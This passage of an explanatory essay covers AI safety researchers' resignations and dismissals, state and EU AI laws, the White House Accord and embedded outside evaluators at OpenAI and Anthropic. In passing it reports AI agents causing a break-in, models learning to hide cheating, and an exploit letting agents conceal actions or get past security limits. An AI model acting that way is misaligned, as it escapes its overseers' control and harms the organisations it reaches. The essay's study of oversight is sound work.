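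In June a group of current and former AI company staff, most of them from OpenAI, asked the companies to stop using such agreements and to protect employees who warn the public about risks. They wrote that AI companies have "strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight", according to NBC Los Angeles' *OpenAI reassigns top AI safety executive Aleksandr Madry*. In a letter published by Senator Schatz's office, several senators asked OpenAI whether it followed the practices it requires of its suppliers, which must not retaliate against staff who report concerns and must provide a channel for such reports.

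### Stated reasons

Not every departure can be counted as a protest. Transformer listed eight people known for their concerns about AI safety who had recently left OpenAI by mid-May 2024, but the company had reportedly fired two of them, and only some of the others explained why they left. The newsletter also found that only three of the ten main contributors to a December 2023 Superalignment grants announcement were still at OpenAI five months later, though this count does not show why each of the others left.

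Several people who left later in 2024 gave reasons that had little to do with protest. Obsolete's *Top OpenAI Catastrophic Risk Official Steps Down Abruptly* includes John Schulman, a co-founder who led alignment work, in what it calls an exodus of safety staff. Schulman moved to Anthropic that August. He said he wanted to do hands-on alignment research, and that a lack of support for it at OpenAI was not his reason for leaving. Miles Brundage, who left in October 2024, wanted more independence, more freedom to publish, and time for problems that affect the whole industry, though he also said that neither OpenAI nor any other frontier developer was ready for AGI.

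Steven Adler, a safety researcher who left OpenAI around the same time, announced his departure in January 2025 and wrote that he was "pretty terrified" by the pace of AI development. He mostly blamed the race between companies, which he said pressures even developers that want to act responsibly to speed up.

Shlegeris wrote in early 2025 that he had talked to many people who left AI companies because they thought their employers weren't cautious enough. Most had not criticised the companies directly afterwards. In his experience, they left mainly because they found the work very unpleasant and thought they could do better research elsewhere. In the same discussion, a former OpenAI employee said that distrust of the company's leaders had been a significant factor in their decision to leave, but its safety policies had not. Had the policies been a factor, the former employee would first have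 checked what security measures OpenAI had and raised specific objections internally, which Hirschman would call trying voice before exit.

A company learns little from people who leave quietly. Dario Amodei asks new recruits at Anthropic to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them. Sukheja, in *Anthropic CEO says he asks new hires to tell rival companies why*, quotes his claim that "almost without fail" the other companies become much more interested in a practice after a few candidates mention it. Amodei benefits from this claim, and he doesn't list the practices that spread this way. But candidates risk little by applying this pressure, since they have no job at the rival company to lose.

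### Resignations in 2026

In February 2026, researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic resigned publicly within about a week of each other (Barrett, 2026, *AI safety shake-up*). One of them, Mrinank Sharma, had led the Anthropic team that developed Constitutional Classifiers and planned to study poetry after leaving. In a letter to colleagues, he warned that the world was in peril from several connected crises, including AI. He also wrote that he had repeatedly seen how hard it was to let values govern actions, but he didn't accuse Anthropic of a specific failure.

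Zoë Hitzig resigned from OpenAI as the company began testing advertisements in ChatGPT. She wrote in the *New York Times* that people had told the chatbot their private fears and problems, and that advertisers could use this information to manipulate them. Her objection concerned the business model more than the risk of losing control of AI.

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on 9 September attracted far more attention. He left over concerns that the company and its competitors weren't developing AI responsibly, according to *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About the Dangers of AI Development* (Associated Press, 2026). He said publicly that AI developers were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that Anthropic had no plan yet, according to *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are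 gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026). In November, the week Anthropic's shares began trading, Coxon pledged to donate his equity, which makes it harder to argue that he has a financial motive.

Shaya Zarkesh left Anthropic at about the same time but waited until 26 November to explain why. He wasn't a safety researcher; he had done reinforcement learning research and then led a research infrastructure team. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026), he wrote that he left partly because he was no longer confident that the world was better off for Anthropic's existence. He still thinks its founders were sincere. But he argues that people who believe Anthropic is more likely than its rivals to do good have an altruistic reason to keep it ahead, and can then justify compromises on safety. He was disturbed by how much it seemed to take before the company would make a decision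 that risked falling behind.

Holly Elmore claims that employees absorb their employer's views, but in Zarkesh's account, people can keep their values and still end up supporting nearly everything the company does. He was also surprised by how much his perspective shifted in the three months after he left, during hundreds of conversations with people at other companies, AI safety researchers and journalists. One person's experience can't settle Elmore's dispute with her critics, especially as he already had doubts when he resigned, but it suggests that some reservations are hard to develop fully while working at a company.

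David Robinson, who left OpenAI in October, wrote an essay for *The Atlantic*. His departure drew less attention than three involuntary ones at OpenAI that month.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI fired Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang on 1 October 2026. All three worked on safety or alignment. Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Balesni had promoted the proposal that companies avoid designs that hide a model's reasoning. Wang had helped organise a July petition for slower frontier development, which over a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed.

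The two sides agree on most of the sequence of events. In September OpenAI began looking for whoever had leaked details of Astra's less readable design to the news site The Information. Its security team called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Security officers found on some of the phones disappearing Signal chats with an outside safety researcher. About a week later OpenAI called the three to separate 2 p.m. meetings and dismissed them, The Wall Street Journal reported.

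OpenAI says it fired the three researchers because they "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". In a 9 October statement, published in full by The Indian Express (2026), the company's research leaders wrote that the investigation had found a significant breach of trust beyond anything in the researchers' own letter. They said that OpenAI had never fired anyone for raising concerns, was very forgiving of good-faith mistakes, and had supported the researchers' work and their willingness to challenge ideas. They would not give details, saying that they generally keep employment matters private. According to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, the company also told NPR that all three had broken its policies more than once, and that the mishandling went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group.

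The researchers think the company used these reasons as a pretext. All three deny sharing confidential information with anyone outside OpenAI, and say they received no written explanation of what they had mishandled. Each heard a somewhat different reason:

- **Korbak** says OpenAI told him it was about how he communicated with METR, which was his job. He believes the real reason was his months of warnings that the company was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.
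- **Balesni** says OpenAI told him that he talked too much to outside safety organisations, and implied that he had leaked intellectual property. He had shared his design proposal with Ryan Greenblatt, but says OpenAI had authorised him to speak to Greenblatt and that he removed company secrets first.
- **Wang** says OpenAI told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She had once needed that access for work and says she asked the company to remove it nearly a year earlier. In September she opened a sensitive message by mistake and reported it immediately.

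Balesni says OpenAI's investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker. Greenblatt denies being the source, and METR has since hired him. OpenAI told the *Journal* that it hadn't approved the use of Signal, that this wasn't the only reason for the dismissals, and that it had no problem with Wang's access to the inbox in itself. The central facts are still in dispute, including what information the researchers mishandled, who received it, and whether the rules were as clear as OpenAI says.

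On 8 October the researchers published a letter to the company's safety leadership, including the board's Safety and Security Committee. They asked OpenAI to keep its promise to embed outside safety auditors, to preserve the monitorability of frontier models, and to support open discussion between its safety researchers and the rest of the field. They also asked it to set written rules on how employees may work with external safety organisations and to share the letter widely among staff. OpenAI said it strongly agreed with the recommendations. The blogger Zvi pointed out in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers* that the company would have said so whether or not it meant it.

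The investigation started with a leak, which supports OpenAI's account. The company also had reason to worry about spies. *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats*, in The Free Press Journal, reports that authorities had recently arrested a man for allegedly bugging its meeting rooms. If OpenAI wanted to punish people for asking it to slow down, it had many other targets, because nearly 400 employees had signed the July petition, according to the researchers' letter. But if it wanted to discourage safety advocacy, dismissing the most prominent advocates would be more effective. OpenAI fired all three researchers at the same time, although Wang's alleged offence had nothing to do with METR or Signal.

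Balesni has since suggested a third possibility. The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* quotes him as partly wishing that it was "just a badly executed investigation mixed with paranoia and lack of sleep". That would fit much of the public evidence, since security staff looking for a leaker would naturally suspect the people who talked most to outsiders, and those were the safety researchers whose jobs required it.

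The best test for retaliation would be to compare how OpenAI treated other employees who did the same things. If people with no record of safety advocacy also used Signal for work or opened the wrong inbox and kept their jobs, the researchers' account would be much more likely to be true. An outside lawyer accepted by both sides could compare the cases and publish only the conclusion, which would protect the privacy that OpenAI gives as its reason for silence. The disappearing messages might have cleared the researchers or incriminated them, so their loss is a problem for everyone.

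### Opinions and information

OpenAI has tolerated harsh opinions from its staff. While he worked there, Korbak posted that he was unhappy with much of what the company did but very happy to be allowed to say so. Balesni wrote publicly that AI was more than 10% likely to kill all humans. At Anthropic, Hubinger publicly agreed with a colleague who had just resigned in protest, and there is no public sign that the company punished him.

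Sharing information puts researchers at much greater risk of dismissal. In April 2024 OpenAI fired two researchers for allegedly leaking information, according to Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks*. Leopold Aschenbrenner worked on the Superalignment team, and Pavel Izmailov had moved from that team to work on reasoning. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. He believes OpenAI was punishing him for taking security concerns to the board, but OpenAI has denied that his concerns led to his dismissal. As in 2026, a researcher known for raising concerns lost his job over contact with outsiders, and the public couldn't see the evidence.

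Employees can't easily avoid the risk by sharing only opinions, because outside evaluators need facts. Anthropic's October agreement with METR gave its staff a clearer rule, which was that they should share information with METR except in categories such as model architectures. Such a rule might have protected Korbak, who could have checked it before sending a message. It would have helped Balesni less, because the danger he was warning about lay in the architectures themselves, though he could still have discussed a general proposal.

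The dismissals may have made staff more cautious, whether or not OpenAI intended it. Korbak told the *Journal* that former colleagues were afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns, and Wang worried that employees would be too frightened to tell auditors what was happening. Both have an interest in making this claim. Auditors could check it by surveying staff anonymously every few months about whether they had held anything back. OpenAI doesn't seem to have published the rules on outside contacts that the letter requested.

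### What companies did after people left

A company may change its conduct soon after a resignation for unrelated reasons. The table lists what followed each of the best-known departures and how likely the departure is to have contributed.

| Departure | What the company did next | Did the departure contribute? |
|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, OpenAI, April 2024 | Dropped the threat to vested equity in May | Very probably, together with Vox's reporting |
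| Sutskever and Leike, OpenAI, May 2024 | Formed a board safety committee the same month | Plausibly, though it was also starting to train a new model |
| Brundage, OpenAI, October 2024 | Broke up his team | His departure was at least the occasion |
| Sharma, Anthropic, February 2026 | Dropped its pledge to pause two weeks later | No sign of a connection |
| Coxon, Anthropic, September 2026 | Promised to embed outside evaluators and called for a slower pace | Probably affected the timing |
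| Korbak, Balesni and Wang, OpenAI, October 2026 | Let some outside evaluators in by November | Hard to tell, since it had promised this in September |
| Zarkesh, Anthropic, letter of November 2026 | Announced a six-week delay to pretraining four days later | Almost certainly not, because the staff moves had begun earlier |

The evidence that a complaint led to a change is strongest for OpenAI's retreat on exit agreements. The change matched the complaint exactly and came within days, and nothing else explains it. OpenAI gave up very little, though, because by its own account it had never used the clause. The evidence is weaker for the safety committee it formed in May 2024. Altman and Greg Brockman had answered Leike by promising to accept delays if a model missed their safety bar, according to Axios' *OpenAI forced to give safety reassurances as top leaders exit* (2024), and the new committee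 was consistent with that promise. But Altman was one of its first members, and it became an independent board committee, under Carnegie Mellon University professor Zico Kolter, only in September.

Former employees have also acted together. In April 2025, a group of them joined outside experts in asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to block OpenAI's plan to free itself from nonprofit control, according to the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #53*. The following month, OpenAI said the nonprofit would keep control. In *OpenAI's Identity Crisis*, an interview with Adler on The Cognitive Revolution, the host called this a clear win for Adler and his allies. OpenAI credited its discussions with civic leaders and the attorneys general. The former employees could describe what the company had promised its staff, but the attorneys general had the legal power to stop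 the restructuring.

Coxon's case shows how resigning and arguing from inside a company can work together. *AISN #81* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) described a surge in public attention to AI risk after his post. Three days after the post, Amodei called for the industry to slow down and Altman agreed to admit outside evaluators. Amodei probably had much of his essay ready, since employees had been asking for a slower pace since July, but Coxon's post gave him a very good moment to publish it. Coxon told the *Journal* that METR's report on the break-in had been a "holy s—" moment. OpenAI had allowed METR's investigation after internal friction over its scope, in which Korbak argued for giving METR more access. So Korbak, who stayed at OpenAI, may have helped bring out the evidence that persuaded Coxon to leave Anthropic.

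The earlier formula gives a rough idea of when leaving does more than staying. In its first example, the developer would accept a cost of up to 5, with outside pressure contributing 1 and insiders' influence 2. If that influence comes equally from four researchers and one leaves quietly, the limit falls to 4.5. If the resignation instead makes headlines and raises outside pressure from 1 to 3, the limit rises to 6.5, and the remaining three can get a safeguard costing 6 adopted, which all four could not have done before.

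When press coverage fades and pressure falls back to 1, the limit drops to 4.5 and stays there until the company hires someone equally persuasive. A public resignation therefore does the most good if the people who stay already have a proposal and aren't too frightened to make it.

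## Laws and outside evaluators alongside internal safety teams

Safety staff need to be able to argue for a safeguard without losing their jobs. AI companies write their own rules on this and can change them. A law could protect these employees whatever their employer wanted, and an outside evaluator could confirm or correct what they report. Internal teams may therefore need outside rules to have much influence, but having these teams may also make such rules less likely.

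Internal safety teams and legal mandates are complements if each works better when the other exists, and substitutes if having a team reduces the need or the demand for rules. A very good team might make a rule unnecessary, but a mediocre one might only convince legislators that no rule is needed, leaving the public with neither a rule nor a good team.

### How laws and insiders help each other

An employee who wants a safeguard normally has to persuade a manager that it is worth the money. If a law requires the safeguard, the employee can go to the company's lawyers, who will worry about it even if the manager doesn't. Neel Nanda hopes safety frameworks will create similar pressure, but executives can rewrite a framework, unlike a law.

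A mandate can also reduce the competitive disadvantage of adopting a safeguard, because it binds competitors too. In the earlier formula, a law lowers C and raises P, which is partly why Jakub Pachocki asked for common limits on models. But a law has this effect only among the companies it covers, and a US state law does little to restrain a Chinese developer that sells nothing there.

Enforcing laws also depends on insiders, because regulators can't punish violations they don't know about. In a hypothetical case with invented numbers, a company can save $20 million by skipping a required safeguard, and the fine is $600 million. If regulators have a 2% chance of finding out, the expected fine is $12 million, which is less than the company saves. If employees can report the violation safely and the chance rises to 10%, the expected fine is $60 million, and the company should expect to lose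 money by skipping the safeguard.

*Management-Based Regulation* (2003), by Cary Coglianese and David Lazer, describes a kind of rule designed to rely on company insiders. A government requires companies to study their own risks, plan how to control them, and keep records for inspectors. Under American food-safety rules, for example, a meat processor has to identify the steps at which contamination could occur, set a control for each one, and record whether the controls worked. Other kinds of rules require a particular technology, such as a chimney filter, or set a result, such as a maximum level of pollution.

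Coglianese and Lazer thought that rules requiring companies to write their own safety plans suit industries whose companies differ a lot and whose results regulators can't easily measure. Frontier AI fits this description because nobody can count the catastrophes that a safety practice prevented, and a developer's staff know much more about its models than any official does. But a company that cares less about safety than the public does may write a plan to satisfy inspectors and then ignore it, so regulators have to check that the plan is good and that the company follows it. An internal safety team with some independence makes this much easier, because its members know whether colleagues follow the plan.

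### How a safety team can weaken the case for rules

Remmelt's argument that safety teams reassure outsiders amounts to saying that they substitute for rules. Companies have used their internal safeguards this way. *Time* magazine reported in June 2023 that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken the EU's AI Act. In a 2022 paper sent to those officials, OpenAI argued that GPT-3 was not in itself a high-risk system and described its own measures against misuse. Daniel Leufer of Access Now, a digital rights group, complained that OpenAI boasted about its safety work but objected when lawmakers proposed to make that work a legal minimum.

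Safety teams can also hire people whom regulators need to judge companies' safety plans. Few people can do that work, and governments usually can't match the salaries developers pay.

The best argument for relying on insiders is that a law can lock companies into the wrong method. In 2025, OpenAI's researchers found that penalising a model for writing down harmful plans can teach it to hide its cheating. A company could drop this practice immediately. If legislators had required it in 2024, when it would have sounded sensible, they might have taken years to repeal the requirement. This is a good reason not to write alignment methods into law, but a much weaker objection to the rules Coglianese and Lazer described, which leave the choice of method to the company.

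### What the laws require

California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations and have over $500 million in annual revenue. They must publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents to the state within 15 days, or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

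SB 53 also protects whistleblowers whose job includes assessing or managing the risk of critical incidents. A company may not punish them for reporting a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the law, to the attorney general, a federal authority, or someone at the company with the power to act on it. An employee who sues must show that the report contributed to the punishment, and the company must then prove, by clear and convincing evidence, that it would have done the same for legitimate reasons.

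These provisions may not cover an engineer who trains models and notices something alarming, because managing that kind of risk isn't the engineer's job. The list of recipients also leaves out journalists and outside evaluators, so the law does little to help employees whose company objects to their contacts with an evaluator, as OpenAI did in the October dismissals.

Large developers must also let these employees report concerns anonymously inside the company, give them monthly updates, and share the reports with officers and directors each quarter. Those reports could show whether anyone asked OpenAI to monitor the test that led to the Hugging Face break-in, which the public record does not establish. If somebody used the channel to complain in the first half of 2026, the directors should have a dated record.

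SB 53 turns a company's promises into legal duties, which gives safety staff something to cite but also gives lawyers a reason to keep the promises modest. OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a compliance document separate from their better-known frameworks. An employee who believes that OpenAI has broken its Preparedness Framework may therefore find that the company had no legal duty to follow it. Less than eight weeks after SB 53 took effect, Anthropic replaced its pledge to pause with softer goals. The law had made firm promises riskier, but Anthropic gave other reasons for the change, and there is no evidence that the law influenced it.

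New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53, but companies will have only 72 hours to report an incident, and fines for repeated violations can reach $3 million. It doesn't seem to include special protection for AI whistleblowers, who would have to rely on the state's general employment law. Lawfare notes that startups dispute Dario Amodei's claim that the $500 million threshold in both laws spares smaller companies the burden.

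Illinois's SB 315 adds independent audits. Auditors make it harder for a company to ignore its own plan, and they give safety staff someone to talk to who doesn't report to their manager. Anthropic supported all three measures, according to The Decoder. In June 2026 Amodei went further and called for mandatory outside testing, with a government agency that could block or withdraw a dangerous model.

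The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, deals most directly with safety teams. Signing is voluntary, but companies that sign can use the code to show that they comply with the AI Act. Since August 2026, the European Commission has had the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose AI, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide revenue. Signatories promise to give the people responsible for managing severe risks enough staff, money, information and computing power. They also promise to let employees challenge decisions about risk and not to retaliate against those who raise concerns. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, and Meta refused.

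If OpenAI had signed such a code in 2023, Jan Leike could have cited it when executives turned down his requests for computing power. They could still have disagreed widely about what counted as "enough," but OpenAI would have had to defend its answer to a regulator as well as to him.

Rules alone don't seem to produce good safety work. *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, gave Anthropic the highest overall grade and ranked Mistral, the leading European developer, last on safety, even though the EU leads on regulation. The comparison is weak evidence about what mandates can do, because the Commission couldn't yet fine anyone in July, and American companies that sell in Europe have the same duties as Mistral. Because they share those duties, the EU's rules also can't explain why Anthropic did so much better than Mistral,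 or why xAI fell from fourth place to seventh. The companies' own choices probably explain most of these differences.

### California's lawsuit

California sued OpenAI in November 2026. Attorney General Rob Bonta described the Hugging Face break-in as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. He blamed a company culture that "prioritizes growth and rapid model development over safety and accountability".

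OpenAI had already given its account of the break-in and the precautions it took afterwards. Bonta's claim about the company's culture is broader than any single incident. The refused computing requests of 2023 and 2024 support it, though the cancelled launch of GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence against it. As of early December, no court had ruled on the claim.

The fines in SB 53 would be small for OpenAI. If each of the 80 incidents were a separate violation and the state won the maximum fine for every one, the total would be $80 million, less than 0.01% of the company's $1.25 trillion valuation. The state may be relying on other laws with larger penalties.

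The case could have more effect through the documents it uncovers. In a civil suit the state can usually demand internal messages, so it may learn what safety staff asked for before July and who refused. Other companies will notice, and some employees may become bolder if they expect a court to read their warnings. But company lawyers may advise staff to stop writing down their concerns, which would end the written record that Derek Shiller thought worth staying for.

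### What insiders asked governments to do

In July 2026 more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed the letter "Pacing the Frontier". They called for an international effort to slow AI development so that safety research could keep up, according to The Wall Street Journal.

This letter is some evidence that working for a developer doesn't make people content with self-regulation. The signers had more access to executives than almost anyone, yet they concluded that the problem needed action beyond their own companies. They may not be typical of their colleagues, though, and signing alongside a thousand others is much safer than objecting to a particular launch.

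On 12 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The first was to open safety practices to outsiders, and *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* (Nolan, 2026) reported that Anthropic would do so permanently. The second was for companies in democratic countries to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of AI progress, with government support where the law made coordination difficult. The third was for democratic governments to seek agreements with authoritarian ones.

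Amodei thought companies should set standards while legislators worked, because laws take time and AI is advancing quickly. He expected this to go better if permanent evaluators could verify what each company did (quoted in The Indian Express, *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). Sam Altman replied that evaluators with employee-like access were a good idea and that OpenAI would have them too (Outlook India, *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*).

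### The White House Accord

Seventeen days later, the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI joined President Trump in signing the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Each company agreed to four layers of oversight: monitoring of its models during training and use, an internal team with the power to make sure the monitoring worked and problems got fixed, an independent auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that would receive reports from both the internal team and the auditor or evaluator.

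The Accord therefore puts an internal team at the centre of the government's approach. Staff at Meta or xAI can cite the Accord when they ask for authority or more people. But the signatories didn't agree on how large or independent the team should be, and Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that they named no common auditor or testing method. A company could probably satisfy the second layer with a team it already had.

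The accord also has no legal force. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that the companies took on no new legal duties, although Trump called the agreement morally binding. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, wrote that the commitments to internal controls and audits should make people more confident in the technology. This is the reassurance that Remmelt warned about, and Meta had refused to sign the European code.

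Legislators could still build on the Accord. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes a clause stating that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations". The Accord would have helped produce a mandate if Congress did so, but it will look much more like a substitute for one if it is still the only national rule in a few years.

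### Evaluators inside the companies

Embedded evaluators work inside an AI developer and have access to its internal systems, but they don't work for the company. They fall between internal teams, which can say little publicly about the many things they see, and regulators, which can compel a company to act but may not understand what they are examining. Embedded evaluators have no power to compel, so their influence depends on what they are allowed to see and publish.

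The terms for outside evaluators have changed quickly. In June, METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the write-up. In August, METR could at least tell readers what OpenAI had removed from its report on the Hugging Face break-in. According to beSpacific's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR wrote that, except where it noted otherwise, OpenAI had redacted nothing important to METR's conclusions.

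METR and Redwood Research accepted worse terms that summer when they tested OpenAI's monitoring. Each sent one researcher from 21 July to 11 August. OpenAI escorted both on site, and they worked on company devices that never left the premises. OpenAI received a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. The Straits Times reported that the company could redact sensitive information and that the evaluators couldn't independently disclose that it had done so.

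Outside reviewers found an exploit that could have hidden hundreds of agent actions, and a possible way for Codex agents to get past their security limits and act with a user's full permissions. OpenAI told the reviewers it had since fixed everything that affected its live safeguards, but they hadn't verified this. The review began the day after OpenAI traced the break-in to its own agents, too late for the findings to prevent it.

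### METR at Anthropic

Anthropic went further on 15 October, when it gave six METR employees company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal access as its own risk assessors. Anthropic's staff may talk to them as they would to colleagues, except about customer data, legally privileged material and model architecture. Anthropic explained in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, because some of it would help attackers or competitors, so it lets evaluators see the evidence and report their conclusions.

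Anthropic can't veto what METR publishes, but it can require redactions in narrow categories agreed beforehand, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks the redactions were justified. Other evaluators have less freedom. CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reported that SecureBio, in the lowest of Anthropic's three access tiers, needs approval to publish. Earlier that week, Reuters reported that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what outside reviewers published, and a person familiar with the talks said Anthropic had recently become more open.

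METR's first big report under these terms showed that even a narrow category of redactions can cover much of the important evidence. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. METR stated its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it was removing confidential information that could help other developers move faster.

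Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment on the central question. They are still better off than readers of the OpenAI pilot, because METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. Anthropic's concern is also reasonable, since an account of how a company speeds up its research is close to instructions for doing the same.

Companies also have some reason to worry about leaks through evaluators, because each outside group with deep access is another target for thieves. METR reported on its website that attackers stole one of its keys to public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its systems. METR believes they got no sensitive information.

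Anthropic compared the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators station examiners inside the largest banks, according to Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026). Jacob Krell, of the security firm Suzu Labs, thought the comparison weakened the company's case. In Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*, he said that large banks get whole teams with decades of established procedure, and argued that six people would spend most of their time keeping up with the documents. Bank examiners also work for the government, and banks can't choose or dismiss them.

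Small teams have still found a lot. In March one METR employee spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's internal monitoring and found several new weaknesses, much as the two researchers later did at OpenAI. METR tested only part of the monitoring, though, so it may never have looked at the traffic in which Anthropic's models reached real organisations from April. Like an internal safety team, an outside evaluator can report a weakness but may be unable to make the company look for similar ones elsewhere.

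### OpenAI's four agreements

OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors on 16 November, the same week as California's lawsuit. METR will look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, and has preliminarily agreed to a second, broader test of the company's monitoring. Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, will place six people at OpenAI for four months to examine whether its models could secretly work against their developers and whether anyone would notice. Transluce, a nonprofit research group, will spend six weeks checking the quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests. Goodfire, an interpretability company, will study models' internal workings during training.

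| Review | People and time | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR, GPT-5.6 Sol, June | Not stated | Model, raw reasoning and a questionnaire | OpenAI had to approve the post |
| METR, Hugging Face break-in, August | Three people, six days on site | Evidence of the agents' behaviour | METR could describe important redactions |
| METR and Redwood, OpenAI's monitoring, July and August | Two people, three weeks | Code, documents and some staff | OpenAI could redact, and the evaluators couldn't independently say so |
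| METR at Anthropic, from October | Six people, ongoing | Like the company's risk staff, without architecture | Narrow redactions, which METR can dispute publicly |
| Apollo at OpenAI, from November | Six people, four months | Selected models, training data and flagged behaviour | Redactions for confidentiality, which Apollo can explain |
| Transluce at OpenAI, from November | Six weeks | Selected models, alignment tests and safety-case documents | No public results on models used only inside OpenAI |

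Apollo's terms with OpenAI are fairly good. OpenAI may ask it to remove confidential information, including evidence behind its conclusions, but not because a finding is unfavourable. The restriction on interviews is more troubling, because Apollo can't publish anything that relies on a conversation with an employee unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can say publicly that OpenAI declined to confirm something. But an evaluator is most likely to need an employee's account when there is no document, and in those cases OpenAI decides whether Apollo can publish it.

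OpenAI said the agreements support its commitments under the White House Accord. thezvi found this plausible and welcomed the agreements, but pointed out that Altman's September promise was much stronger. All the engagements are short pilots. The assessors have no access to Slack, where much of the company's internal discussion happens, and OpenAI limits whom they can talk to. None of the four has the job of checking whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which was the main purpose of evaluators in Amodei's proposal.

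The Accord requires signatories to work with an independent evaluator, and OpenAI easily meets that requirement with four respected ones. It does not require OpenAI to give them the same access as an employee. OpenAI may still do so, because it describes the current work as a first phase and expects longer engagements later.

Mikita Balesni says that in his last week at OpenAI he saw outside auditors negotiating over small improvements in access. He says he asked colleagues why this was happening when Altman had already promised employee-like access, and nobody had a good answer. He and the two researchers dismissed with him think the new arrangement makes it easy for OpenAI to hide what it wants. OpenAI says it aims to balance access against security and confidentiality, and that it developed its procedures with input from the assessors.

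OpenAI acknowledged in a footnote that METR had wanted a broader survey of misalignment than the company agreed to. Goodfire's independence is also open to question. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, and thezvi thought its work looked a lot like a contractor's. The Information reported that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, but Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down.

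### Evaluators required by law

Companies can decline to invite outside evaluators back, which gives evaluators who want to return some reason to be lenient. METR doesn't need the companies' money, as it had raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August, but it does need their permission. Experts also told Reuters they worried about companies choosing their own reviewers.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) suggested legislation that would require embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and audits, speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower pace at the frontier. He still believes in what he calls a "Race to the Top", in which companies copy each other's good practices to attract staff and customers. This partly worked in autumn 2026, when OpenAI promised within a day to match Anthropic's evaluators, then admitted evaluators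 on narrower terms two months later.

A law could set the terms the two companies negotiated separately: who chooses the evaluator, how long access lasts, what a company may redact, and whether employees can speak to evaluators in private. METR had asked developers for private interviews the day before Anthropic announced its agreement. The law could also add evaluators to SB 53's list of people to whom an employee may safely report a danger, which would put almost no burden on developers.

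OpenAI and Transluce plan a follow-up for early 2027, which may be the most useful of these reviews for judging internal safety teams. OpenAI plans to show Transluce how evaluation results affect its decisions to release models. If OpenAI lets Transluce publish its findings, outsiders could compare what the tests found with what executives did.
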